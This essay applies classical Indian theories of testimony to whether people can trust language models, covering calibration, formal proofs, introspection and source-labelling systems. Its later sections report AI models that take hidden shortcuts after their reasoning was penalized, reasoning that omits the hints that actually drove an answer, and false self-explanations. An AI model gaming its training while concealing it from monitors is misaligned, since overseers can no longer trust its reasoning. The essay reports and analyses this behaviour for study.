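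How much reason a listener has to check an answer also depends on what it advises. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that advice that understates urgency can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that overstates it mainly increases the use of health services. A person with chest pain therefore has more reason to check an answer that tells her to stay at home than one that tells her to go to hospital.

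The reassuring answer is also the one she is most likely to accept. Shah reports that the Buddhist logicians thought it natural for people to take a speaker's authority for granted when his words suit their wishes. The logicians added that people should examine whether he has that authority before staking their lives on such words.

Jayanta's other reason for letting people act before checking was that they would soon find out whether what they had been told was true. This reason works for a student, who loses a few days if the book is bad, and for a cook who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. The voter who was given the wrong deadline will also find out, but perhaps only when an official tells her that she is too late to register.

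Nyāya's default of believing first suits a chatbot when nobody has found it unreliable on the subject and the listener would notice a mistake early, before it did much harm. People now have concrete reasons to doubt chatbots on election deadlines and urgent symptoms, so Dignāga's demand for evidence about the source is the better guide there. Dharmakīrti's demand for a guarantee is too strict for either subject, since it would also rule out the doctor and the state's website.

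A voter who has never heard of these studies has no concrete ground for doubt, and on Jayanta's account she does nothing wrong by believing the answer. Picascia observes that Nyāya places most of the burden on the community in which a person learns, while Buddhist epistemology places it on the person. In a village, people soon hear that a neighbour gives bad directions, but each chatbot user encounters its mistakes in private, and the wrong deadline looks like the right one. Unless someone collects the answers, checks them and publishes the results, each voter has only her own conversation to go by.

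## Statements that nobody present can check

Researchers can publish a chatbot's error rate on voting deadlines because election offices know the right answers. Nobody can check what a woman's late father would have wanted done with his house, or whether her illness will return within ten years. If she asks a language model, her best evidence that its answers are right may be its record on other questions. Nyāya and Buddhist philosophers had the same difficulty with scripture, and both argued from the claims people could test to those they could not.

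### Seen and unseen matters

Sūtra 1.1.8 of *Gautama's Nyayasutras* separates words about seen things (*dṛṣṭārtha*) from words about unseen things (*adṛṣṭārtha*), such as heaven. Vātsyāyana applies the division to the assertions of both ordinary people and sages. He holds that people can ascertain unseen things too, by inference.

According to Vācaspati, a listener can't infer heaven directly, because nothing in this world is a sign of it in the way that smoke is a sign of fire. But she can infer that a statement about heaven is true from the fact that a trustworthy speaker made it.

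It is less clear who has to have seen the thing. On Vātsyāyana's reading, a matter is unseen if people do not perceive it in this world. Uddyotakara also offered a reading on which the division depends on whether the speaker has perceived the thing or only inferred it. Vācaspati thought that sages do perceive heaven. So when an ordinary man talks about heaven, it is unseen in two ways, since neither he nor his listener has perceived it.

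These readings can classify the same statement from a language model differently. A model has not watched water boil, but anyone with a thermometer can check its statements about boiling water. A reader's own ability to check an answer is what matters when she is deciding whether to believe it.

Chatterjee counts scientists' statements about atoms, electrons and vitamins as testimony about unseen matters, along with religious statements. Most people still take the scientific statements on trust, although laboratories can test them. The woman's question about her illness is similar, because the answer will become clear in time, but there may be no way left to find out her father's wishes about the house.

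### From medicine to the Veda

Gautama's comparison of the Veda with medical texts and spells, in sūtra 2.1.68, is an argument for believing it on unseen matters. With Vātsyāyana's explanation, it runs:

1. People who follow the medical texts get the results that the texts promise, and spells against poison, ghosts and lightning work too.
2. They work because the people who taught them were trustworthy.
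3. The same people saw and taught the rest of the Veda.
4. So the rest of the Veda is trustworthy as well, including the parts about heaven.

Vātsyāyana says that the ground of trustworthiness is "equally present in both". He also points to a test outside medicine. The Veda tells a man who wants to acquire a village to perform a certain sacrifice, and Vātsyāyana thinks people have seen this come true. The test is useful because it concerns a sacrifice, which is closer than medicine to the claims about heaven.

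Earlier in the same chapter, an opponent uses this reasoning against the Veda. The Veda promises a son to a man who performs a particular sacrifice, but some men perform it and have no son. The opponent argues that if the Veda is wrong about a result everyone can see, we should not believe it about heaven either. Gautama replies that something was wrong with the rite, the performer or the materials.

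The performer may be at fault in any one failed ritual. But if we credit the text for every success and blame the performer for every failure, no result can count against the text. Defenders of language models do something similar when they blame each wrong answer on a badly worded question.

The successes also need checking, because many snakes that bite people are harmless, and venomous ones sometimes inject no venom. A man who recites a spell over every snakebite will therefore see many recoveries even if the spell does nothing. To find out whether it works, he would have to compare his patients with people who had the same kind of bite and no spell.

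### The same argument for the Buddha

Dignāga reached a similar conclusion, although he counted testimony as inference. In his verse he says only that the words of credible people are alike in being reliable, and he doesn't specify what he is comparing. Picascia follows the scholar Helmut Krasser, who takes Dignāga to mean that such people are equally reliable about things we can verify and things we cannot. Krasser also thinks that Dignāga modelled this distinction on Nyāya's division of testimony.

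Dharmakīrti developed the verse into a procedure, which Tillemans describes in detail in *Scripture, Logic, Language*. It relies on dividing objects into three kinds. People can perceive some, such as vases, and can prove others, such as impermanence, by ordinary inference. A few, such as the different heavens and the detailed workings of karma, are "radically inaccessible", and people may argue from scripture only about these. They must first establish that neither perception nor ordinary inference refutes the text, and that its claims about inaccessible things do not contradict one another.

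Tillemans calls this "essentially an inductive argument". The text has proved right wherever people could test it, so they should also trust it where they can't. Dharmakīrti gives a second version in which the tested claims are the four noble truths, the Buddha's central teaching about suffering and how to end it. A text that is right about its main subject gives people more reason to believe the rest than one that is right only about some details.

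The earlier Buddhist Āryadeva also argued in the other direction. He said that non-Buddhist teachers are mistaken about things that reasoning can reach, so they must be mistaken about things it cannot reach. This argument has the same form as the one about the childless sacrificer but a different target.

Dharmakīrti allowed sensible people to act on a scripture that had passed the tests because they had no other way to pursue religious goals. He did not think that passing the tests made scripture a source of knowledge, which fits his general doubt that anyone can establish a speaker's reliability.

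Both sides used the argument to support their own scriptures. Vācaspati gives the Buddha as an example of a speaker whose truthfulness nobody can correctly infer. The Veda and the Buddha's teaching disagree about unseen matters, so at least one side must have used the argument to reach a false conclusion. Success in tests therefore can't be enough to show that a speaker is right about unseen matters, unless one side had misjudged its own successes.

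### The hidden premise

Both arguments depend on the premise that a speaker's reliability has a single cause, which works the same way on seen and unseen matters. Without it, a perfect record in medicine is no evidence that the speaker is right about heaven. A kitchen thermometer may be right every time between 0 and 100 degrees but useless in a furnace, because the liquid that makes it accurate in the kitchen boils away.

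Vātsyāyana attributes the reliability of testimony to the speaker's knowledge, compassion and wish to tell the truth. Compassion and honesty could plausibly extend to every subject. A physician who wants her patients to recover probably won't deceive them about the afterlife either. But treating fevers has taught her nothing about the afterlife, so she can speak about it sincerely without knowing whether what she says is true.

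As Jayanta's account of attachment implies, a person may be honest about some matters but not others. Vācaspati describes a traveller whom a robber has stripped of everything he owned. The traveller asks the robber for directions, and the robber gives correct ones because he no longer has any motive to mislead. Nobody would infer from this that the robber can be trusted with money. Knowledge can also be limited to certain subjects. Freschi points out that a historian who can reconstruct every stage of a war may still be unable to say what people ought to do. This matters for the Veda, whose unseen subjects include duty.

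*पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* ("The Nyāya authors on the Veda's having an author"), a page that reproduces a scholarly discussion, describes how the school tried to close the gap. Its philosophers tended to equate reliability with omniscience, so success in medicine would be evidence of extraordinary knowledge that extends to everything.

Omniscience would be a cause that works the same way in both domains, but good medicine is poor evidence of omniscience. A person can learn which plants reduce a fever by watching patients, without knowing anything else unusual.

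Jayanta rejected the claim that medicine and the Veda had the same author. He held that Caraka and other human beings wrote the medical texts, while God composed the Veda (Freschi 2012, *Nyāya approach to the validity of Sacred Texts*). He kept medicine only as an example of the general rule that what a reliable author composes is true. He therefore needed separate support for the reliability of the Veda's author, and he appealed to the fact that exemplary people agree in accepting the Veda.

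Exemplary people's agreement in accepting the Veda would be good evidence if they had reached it independently. Their agreement adds little if they accepted the Veda because their teachers did, or if people called them exemplary partly because they accepted it.

Later Nyāya authors gave God a larger role. *The Nyāyakusumāñjali's Injection of Revelation into Philosophy* (2025), an article on Udayana, suggests that they came to doubt whether human seers could have learned about such matters by meditation alone. Mīmāṃsā and Vedānta philosophers objected that this was circular, because Nyāya seemed to use the Veda to prove God's existence and God to establish the Veda's authority. According to the article, Udayana avoided the circularity by using the Veda's content as evidence for an omniscient author without first assuming that the Veda was authoritative.

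Picascia gives Jayanta's reasons for being stricter about rituals than about everyday matters. Rival philosophers dispute what the Veda says about unseen things, which creates doubt. The rituals take great effort and wealth, and the performer can't tell from the result whether he was right to perform them. Jayanta concludes that it would be unreasonable to act before confirming that the Veda is a source of knowledge.

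His rule is demanding because it requires confirmation where it is hardest to get. The woman with the illness would need a reason to trust the model's long-range forecasts before she sold her business because of one. The model's success with recipes and train times would not give her that reason.

### A record that covers only some of the answers

Some invented figures show how much a good record can leave out. Suppose that people can check 70 per cent of the questions they put to a model, and that it answers 95 per cent of these correctly. On the other 30 per cent, which nobody checks, it is right 60 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is

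0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.665 + 0.18 = 0.845,

or 84.5 per cent. The record shows 95 per cent, because it contains only the answers that people could check.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 700 that people can check | 665 | 35 |
| 300 that they cannot check | 180 | 120 |

The model gives 155 wrong answers, and 120 of them, about 77 per cent, never appear in its record. Even its overall accuracy of 84.5 per cent is too optimistic for someone whose question cannot be checked. The model is right on 60 per cent of such questions, and she cannot learn this from the record.

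A thousand more checks on questions of the first kind would measure the 95 per cent more precisely but leave the 60 per cent unknown. The model's overall accuracy would be 66.5 per cent if it were right about none of the unchecked questions and 96.5 per cent if it were right about all of them, and the record would be the same in either case. Choosing a figure in between requires an assumption about how the two kinds of question are related, and Dignāga assumes that the model is equally accurate on both.

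Sometimes a tester can replace this assumption with a measurement. Experts may be able to check many of the 300 answers that ordinary users can't, such as those about the clauses in a ninety-page lease. If lawyers, doctors and other experts checked a random 100 of these and found 60 right, the true accuracy on such questions would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. A tester can also check forecasts by recording them and waiting, but neither method works for claims about a dead man's last thoughts.

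### Does reliability carry over in language models?

The argument from medicine required the same author for both kinds of text. A language model seems to meet this condition, since one network produces both the answers that people can check and those they can't. But the network can get different answers right for different reasons. An arithmetic answer may be right because training rewarded correct results, and an answer about boiling water may be right because thousands of texts agree. Neither cause can make an answer about a particular dead man's wishes right.

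Even where people can check the answers, success varies with the subject. Lee compares models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using scales that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and a model that does well in one subject generally does well in the other, but both subjects have answers that software can check.

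Research judgement is harder to mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that top its index of general capability. Those two roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the tasks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

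That last result matters to anyone who asks a model to check its own answers. If the model misjudges quality in the same places where it makes mistakes, it will tend to approve those mistakes.

According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), benchmark scores can mislead because tests often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. The first reason is the problem of the 70 per cent. The second makes that problem worse, because training for the tests raises scores on checkable questions without necessarily improving anything else.

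The shortfall may also be hard for a user to notice. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thought it close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A reader who checks for invented citations may find none and still miss poor judgement.

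A model that was less accurate on some subjects would do less harm if its stated confidence fell with its accuracy. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, the gap was 38.6 points, so the model's calibration on trivia was a poor guide to its calibration on misconceptions.

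In the same results, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.53 on the trivia questions but 0.79 on TruthfulQA, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On trivia, its overall confidence was about right but barely indicated which answers were correct. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its overall confidence was off but was a better guide to which answers were correct. "Well calibrated" is therefore too coarse a description to carry from one subject to another.

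Other studies find little useful information in models' stated confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy when models trained to follow instructions wrote long answers to scientific questions. The models mostly gave the same few high scores, whether they were right or wrong.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence could show which of its answers need a warning. The researchers ranked answers by three measures of confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the measures had identified the errors, hedging only those answers should have helped readers more than hedging every answer, but hedging every answer worked just as well. They concluded that a model's confidence often does not show when it is wrong.

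Training models to report their confidence has given more encouraging results. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes one such method, CREDO, which kept its advantage over other methods when models trained on mathematics were tested on code, and vice versa, without further training. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning also became better calibrated on general knowledge and hard science questions, though their calibration there remained imperfect.

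Training on the same kind of questions as the test may not be best. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), researchers adjusted how models word their confidence, using one question set at a time. Adjusting on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, cut one measure of error on MMLU's exam questions by 0.36. Adjusting on MMLU itself cut it by only 0.11, with large differences between models.

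So part of what makes a model well calibrated can carry over to new subjects. But all of these experiments used questions with known answers, since nobody could have scored them otherwise. Moving from mathematics to code, like moving from fevers to broken bones, stays within seen matters. The results give some encouragement about unseen matters, but they don't measure calibration there.

### Proofs that a machine checks

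For some claims, a model can supply evidence that makes its own reliability irrelevant, because readers can check that evidence themselves. Suppose it states that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number. A reader who can't factor a 21-digit number would have to trust the model. But if it adds that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, she can confirm the claim by multiplying the two factors, whether the model reasoned its way to them or guessed them. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found these factors in 1903 after long work, but multiplying them by hand takes a few minutes.

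A machine-checked proof extends this to arguments too long for a person to follow. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then examines every step and accepts it only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result does not depend on how the model found the proof or on the fluent wording that misleads human readers.

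The reader still has to trust several things, but not the model's claim that the proof is correct. The kernel could contain a bug, or the computer could malfunction. Developers keep kernels small so that experts can inspect them, and people can run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. The file might also assume too much. A model could add the theorem itself as an axiom, making the "proof" trivial, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

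The most troublesome gap is between the formal statement and what the reader wanted to know. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who overlooks this convention may think a proof establishes more than it does. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7" has a valid proof because there are no even primes greater than 2. Someone who understands the subject must therefore read the definitions and the theorem, but can skip the thousands of lines of proof between them.

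When a proof supports a claim about the physical world, anyone relying on it must also trust its assumptions. A proof that a bridge will carry a certain load depends on figures for the strength of the steel, which a proof checker cannot verify.

In Nyāya terms, a reader who runs a model's proof through a checker such as Lean no longer relies on the model's testimony. She infers from the checker's result that the theorem holds, and she may rely on the testimony of the people who built and inspected the checker. If the model merely tells her that Lean accepted the proof, she is relying on the model's testimony again. This application to proof checkers goes beyond the classical texts.

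Gautama's distinction between claims a reader can check and claims she cannot helps to show the limits of formal proof. A proof lets her check a claim she otherwise could not, provided that the claim follows from premises she accepts. Many claims about numbers and programs meet this condition, but claims about the father's wishes do not follow from any axioms.

### What models say about how they work

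It is hard to argue from a model's good record on other subjects that its statements about itself are true. Its correct answers about chemistry can come from textbooks, but no textbook describes what happened inside the network a second ago. A user who infers that the model must be right about its own workings, because it is right about chemistry and nothing is closer to those workings, overlooks this difference.

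Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who found the internal pattern for Texas, also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one group of patterns computed the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it incorrectly said that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. People have written many explanations of addition, so the model could produce one without any access to its own procedure.

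Later experiments suggest that models sometimes do have a little access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model beforehand that he might plant a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it noticed one. Because he knew what he had planted, he could check whether the reply was right.

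Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey chose the most favourable place and strength for the pattern. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one. In the successful cases, the model said it noticed something before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own output.

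In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity before the word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Unlike a parrot's speech, this report depended on the speaker's internal state, but it was false because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the "intention".

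Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20 per cent from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The ability collapsed when they changed the wording of the task or offered the model a choice of concepts. The model could still identify which of four strengths they had used to plant a pattern, with up to 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 25. A self-report may therefore be informative about one aspect of a state but not about another.

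### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take this as an account of how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

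Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it says it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The drop in mentions therefore did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts, though a developer who looked only at the reasoning might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

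The hidden premise clearly failed in this episode. Before the penalty, mentions were a fair guide to shortcuts because the two had a common cause. The penalty acted directly on the mentions, which weakened their connection to shortcuts. An observer who kept relying on the old record would have become more confident even though the mentions were now weaker evidence.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it inaccurately describes what led the model to its answer. If it contains a valid argument from premises the reader can check, she can accept the conclusion on the strength of that argument. Chen and colleagues' results matter more when she wants to know why the model recommended one medicine over another, perhaps because she suspects that an advertisement in its input influenced the choice.

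### Reports of motives and feelings

Researchers can check some statements about motives with a test like Chen's. If a model says it recommended a hotel for its price, a researcher can change the price and see whether the recommendation changes. She can then change something the model did not mention, such as the order of the list. If only the order makes a difference, the stated motive is wrong. The test shows what influenced the answer, which is usually what the user needs to know. It does not show whether the model had a motive in Nyāya's sense, which would require a desire and a self to have it.

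Reports of feelings are a harder case. When a man says his tooth hurts, his listener has more to go on than his words. Jha's notes to the *Nyāya-sūtra* mention a view that each person perceives his own self inwardly and has to infer the selves of others. The listener knows from her own case that such words go with pain, and her body is similar to the speaker's, so she has good reason to think the same cause works the same way in both of them.

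A language model learned to produce sentences about toothache from text by people who could feel it, and that training would make such sentences probable whether or not the model felt anything. Developers also train models on how to talk about themselves, so "I enjoy this kind of question" is weak evidence of enjoyment, and "I have no feelings" is equally weak evidence that the model has none.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a simpler report, warning that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a sign of uncertainty inside the model. Researchers can settle the matter for confidence by counting right answers, but they have nothing comparable to count for enjoyment.

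Lindsey's method cannot currently show that a model's reports of feelings are true. A researcher might plant the pattern that goes with joy in a model and find that it reliably reported joy. This would show that the model can detect the pattern, which she first identified by seeing when the network processes text about joy. Whether any feeling accompanies the pattern would remain as uncertain as before. To trust the model's reports of feelings because its reports of planted patterns are accurate, we would need a reason to think that the same cause makes both kinds of report true, and at present nobody has one.

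## AI systems built or audited with Nyāya's categories

If a separate program runs a model's searches and records them, it can check the model's report that it searched a mailbox, though nobody can yet check a model's report of joy. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system that checks a model's reports against such records and takes most of its categories from Nyāya. Two other 2026 projects used Nyāya's four sources of knowledge to train models on logic puzzles and to audit a religious chatbot.

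### Labels and receipts

NabaOS is meant for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email search to carry out tasks. The model only requests a search. A separate program, the runtime, performs it and so has its own record of what happened. The procedure has six steps:

1. The user asks whether Alice has written about the deadline.
2. The runtime searches the mailbox and writes a receipt with the name of the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts such as senders and subjects. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
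3. The runtime gives the model the question, the search results and the receipt's number, and instructs it to label each factual claim by its source.
4. The model writes an answer, with a label and a receipt number for each claim.
5. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.
6. The user sees the answer with trust levels, which range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Suppose the model answers, "Alice sent you three emails. She seems worried about the deadline. I found nothing from Bob. Reuters expects interest rates to rise. Most projects like yours finish late." All but the last claim are close to Basu's examples.

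| Claim | Label | What the program checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sent three emails | Perception | The receipt shows three results | The search missed a fourth email |
| She seems worried | Inference | The results include emails from Alice | Nothing in them suggests worry |
| Nothing from Bob | Absence | The search returned no results | The model misspelled Bob's surname |
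| Reuters expects rates to rise | Testimony | The runtime fetched a Reuters page | The page has a different forecast, or Reuters is mistaken |
| Most such projects finish late | Ungrounded | Nothing | Anything |

If the model had written "five emails", the program would have flagged the claim because the receipt showed three. The model would also have had no valid receipt to cite for a search it had made up.

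The "zero-knowledge proofs" in Basu's title show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. They take minutes per answer, while NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds. They also address a different problem, since a model can run as designed and still produce a falsehood.

### How many errors the checks caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained planted errors, with 200 answers for each of six kinds of error. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that predicts errors from features of the text.

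| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS (%) | Caught by the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2 | 65 |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3 | 60 |
| Wrong fact | 89.1 | 68 |
| Wrong count | 87.6 | 71 |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3 | 72 |
| Invented source | 78.4 | 58 |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, with false alarms on 4 per cent of the clean answers. The six kinds of error were equally common, so their detection rates should also average 91 per cent, but they average only about 87 per cent. The rates by language do average 91 per cent, and Basu does not explain the discrepancy.

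Even the lower figure would be useful. If 100 out of 1,000 answers contained an error, the program would flag 87 of them, along with 36 of the other 900. About three flags in ten would be false alarms, but only 13 of the 877 unflagged answers would contain an error.

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, which often changed a number or a name that the program could look up. If Alice asks whether the deadline could move and the model writes that she will miss it, the receipt may contain nothing that contradicts this. Catching an inference presented as fact also depends partly on the model labelling its claims accurately. Models followed the labelling instruction between 85 and 92 per cent of the time, and NabaOS treats the whole answer as ungrounded when they don't.

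In the test, 98.7 per cent of "Fully Verified" claims were correct, compared with 71.2 per cent of "Ungrounded" claims and 23.4 per cent of "Unreliable" ones. A user who sees the "Ungrounded" label should conclude that no receipt supports the claim, not that the claim is false.

### Whose perception it is

Basu calls the system an engineering adaptation and does not offer it as an interpretation of Nyāya. Basu credits one of its categories, absence, to the Mīmāṃsā philosopher Kumārila. Gautama's list of four sources of knowledge does not include it.

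The label "perception" departs further from Nyāya, which classifies an awareness by how it arose in the person who has it. A user who reads "Alice sent you three emails" has only read a sentence about her mailbox, so for her the claim is testimony at best, as is everything else in the answer. She would have to open the emails to perceive them.

The label can also hide a human speaker. Suppose Alice writes in an email that the deadline has moved to Friday, and the model repeats this. NabaOS labels the claim perception because it comes directly from a tool's output. But Alice may be mistaken, and NabaOS would have labeled the same sentence testimony if the model had found it on a website. A label closer to Nyāya would name Alice as the speaker.

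In Nyāya, a source of knowledge never produces error, but a few of the claims NabaOS labeled "Fully Verified" were false, mostly because the tool had returned wrong data. The label therefore records where a claim appears to come from.

The receipts fit Nyāya better than the labels do. They help with what Nyāya calls confirmation, since the user can infer from a receipt that the number three came from her mailbox. She then relies on the people who built the runtime as well as on the model.

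### Training models to reason in stages

NabaOS leaves the model's reasoning alone. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, tried to change it by training two small models on logic puzzles with worked solutions. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had 20 examples. The larger, with 8 billion, had 55, five of them deliberately flawed to show common mistakes. In both cases Sathish kept a fifth of the examples for monitoring the training. Each solution goes through six stages:

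1. **Doubt:** state what is uncertain, and which of five types of doubt it is.
2. **Sources:** sort the evidence into perception, inference, comparison and testimony.
3. **Argument:** give a thesis, a reason, a general rule with a concrete example, the application of the rule to this case, and the conclusion.
4. **Counterfactual test:** assume that the conclusion is false and derive a contradiction.
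5. **Fallacies:** check for five kinds of bad reason.
6. **Ascertainment:** give the answer, and say whether it is knowledge or a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

Sathish attributes the method to Navya-Nyāya, the later school associated with Gaṅgeśa. But Gautama already includes all six stages among the topics he lists in the first sūtra, and little in them is distinctive of Gaṅgeśa.

In one test puzzle, Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice does not have the dog, Bob has the cat, and Carol does not have the fish. The larger model correctly concluded that Alice has the fish and Carol the dog. Sathish presents its answer as a complete success, but several of the stages are nearly empty. The model classified the doubt as *vipratipatti*, which Sathish defines as contradictory testimony, although no two statements in the puzzle conflict. It gave a general rule without a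 concrete example. Its fallacy check consisted of the word "No" five times, and it did not label the conclusion as either knowledge or a hypothesis. The format checker accepted the answer because it mainly tested for the right headings and permitted terms.

Each model met even this standard on only four of ten test puzzles. Sathish reports that the larger model got all ten answers right and the smaller one got half of them right, but the detailed results include grades for only the four answers from each model that the program could read. Of those, the larger model got all four right and the smaller one got two.

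The reported margin of error, 51 to 100 per cent, also points to four answers. When all *n* answers are right, a standard formula puts the lower limit at

*n* / (*n* + 3.84),

which is 0.51 for four answers and 0.72 for ten. The larger model may have solved some of the other six puzzles, since Sathish shows an unreadable answer that was correct. But the detailed results establish only four.

There is also little evidence that the training improved the larger model's reasoning. The larger model scored 40 per cent both before and after training, while the smaller one rose from 0 to 20 per cent. Sathish cut the answers short in this comparison, so it is weak evidence either way. The full answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, roughly ten times the length of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

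The sorting of evidence departs furthest from Nyāya. Sathish's glossary defines perception as the facts stated in the problem and extends testimony to "established logical principles". In the puzzle about pets, "Bob has the cat" therefore counts as perception, and the rule that a person who cannot have one item must have one of the others counts as testimony. Nyāya would come closer to reversing these labels. The model gets the fact about Bob's cat only from someone's words. The rule serves the same role as "where there is smoke, there is fire" in an inference, and is not anyone's report.

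The last stage is the most promising for users, because a model that output "I need more evidence" would guess less. But every puzzle in the test had a definite answer, so the test could not show whether training had this effect. Sathish leaves questions without definite answers to future work.

### A religious chatbot in Bali

*Uncovering Algorithmic Avidyā in Generative AI* (Dana and Adnyana, 2026; *avidyā* means "ignorance") uses the four sources to audit Gita-GPT, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of the *Bhagavad Gītā*, a Hindu scripture. Balinese Hindus combine such scriptures with local texts, customary law and rules that depend on place, time and circumstance. Dana and Adnyana wrote 15 prompts meant to expose mistakes, compared the answers with Balinese authorities, and sorted the failures under the four sources.

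The clearest failure concerned testimony. When asked for the first verse of the *Gītā*'s nineteenth chapter, the chatbot answered with a genuine verse from chapter two. The *Gītā* has only eighteen chapters, and a teacher who knew the text would have pointed that out.

Other cases fit their categories less well. The chatbot said that a surgeon with blood on his clothes could enter a temple if his heart was pure, but a Balinese text forbids it. The researchers call this a failure of perception, using "perception" to mean awareness of local circumstances. But a visitor would learn the temple's rule from the words of a priest or a notice, so the chatbot lacked testimony or failed to use it.

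The audit also changes the meaning of comparison, extending it from the reference of words to analogies in general, such as whether filtered wastewater can serve as holy water. It lists a question about online shaming and karma under both comparison and inference, with the same verdict each time. If one answer fits two categories equally well, the categories do not identify what went wrong.

Because of this repetition, the tables contain 14 different cases. The chatbot passed three and failed 11, but the researchers then criticise two of the three passes. When Balinese texts conflicted with the *Manusmṛti*, an ancient Hindu law book, the chatbot advised the user to follow his conscience. The table marks this as a pass, but the discussion calls it a "fatal failure". The study does not report a second grader or a comparison with another model. Fourteen difficult questions to one chatbot are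 far too little evidence for its conclusion that generative AI is fundamentally incapable of mediating sacred knowledge.

Dana and Adnyana recast testimony as a question about where the training data came from, which keeps Nyāya's concern with the speaker. They propose a new model trained on authoritative local texts, with priests reviewing its interpretations. Better texts might have helped with the surgeon's question, but they would not by themselves have prevented the error about chapter nineteen, because the chatbot attached a false reference to a genuine verse it already had. A priest who reviewed that answer would have noticed the false reference.

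### What a user can learn from a source label

A patient who asks an AI system about his two medicines might read: "The leaflet for A warns against taking it with B. A low dose should still be safe. Many people take both." If the system labels these sentences as a quotation, an inference and an ungrounded claim, he knows that the warning comes from the leaflet and the reassurance from the model. He can open the leaflet, ask a pharmacist about the low dose, and ignore the last sentence. Without the labels, he might have trusted all three sentences as much as the leaflet.

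Labels are more useful when someone can check them by a fixed procedure. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for agents in regulated businesses, with four types of claim loosely based on Nyāya's four sources: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. Suppose an agent offers an insurance applicant a price because her debts are low, her credit score is at least 700 and she has made no claims for three years. An auditor can confirm that these details match her file, that the company's rule gives this price for them, and that the rule appears in the company's policy.

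The alternative is to use other models as judges. Kadaboina tried this with 100 short programs, each in its original form and in a version with a planted bug. Three Anthropic models, voting by majority, caught 98 per cent of the bugs but also flagged 27 per cent of the originals. Some of the flagged originals had real faults that the standard tests had missed, so the true rate of false alarms was unclear.

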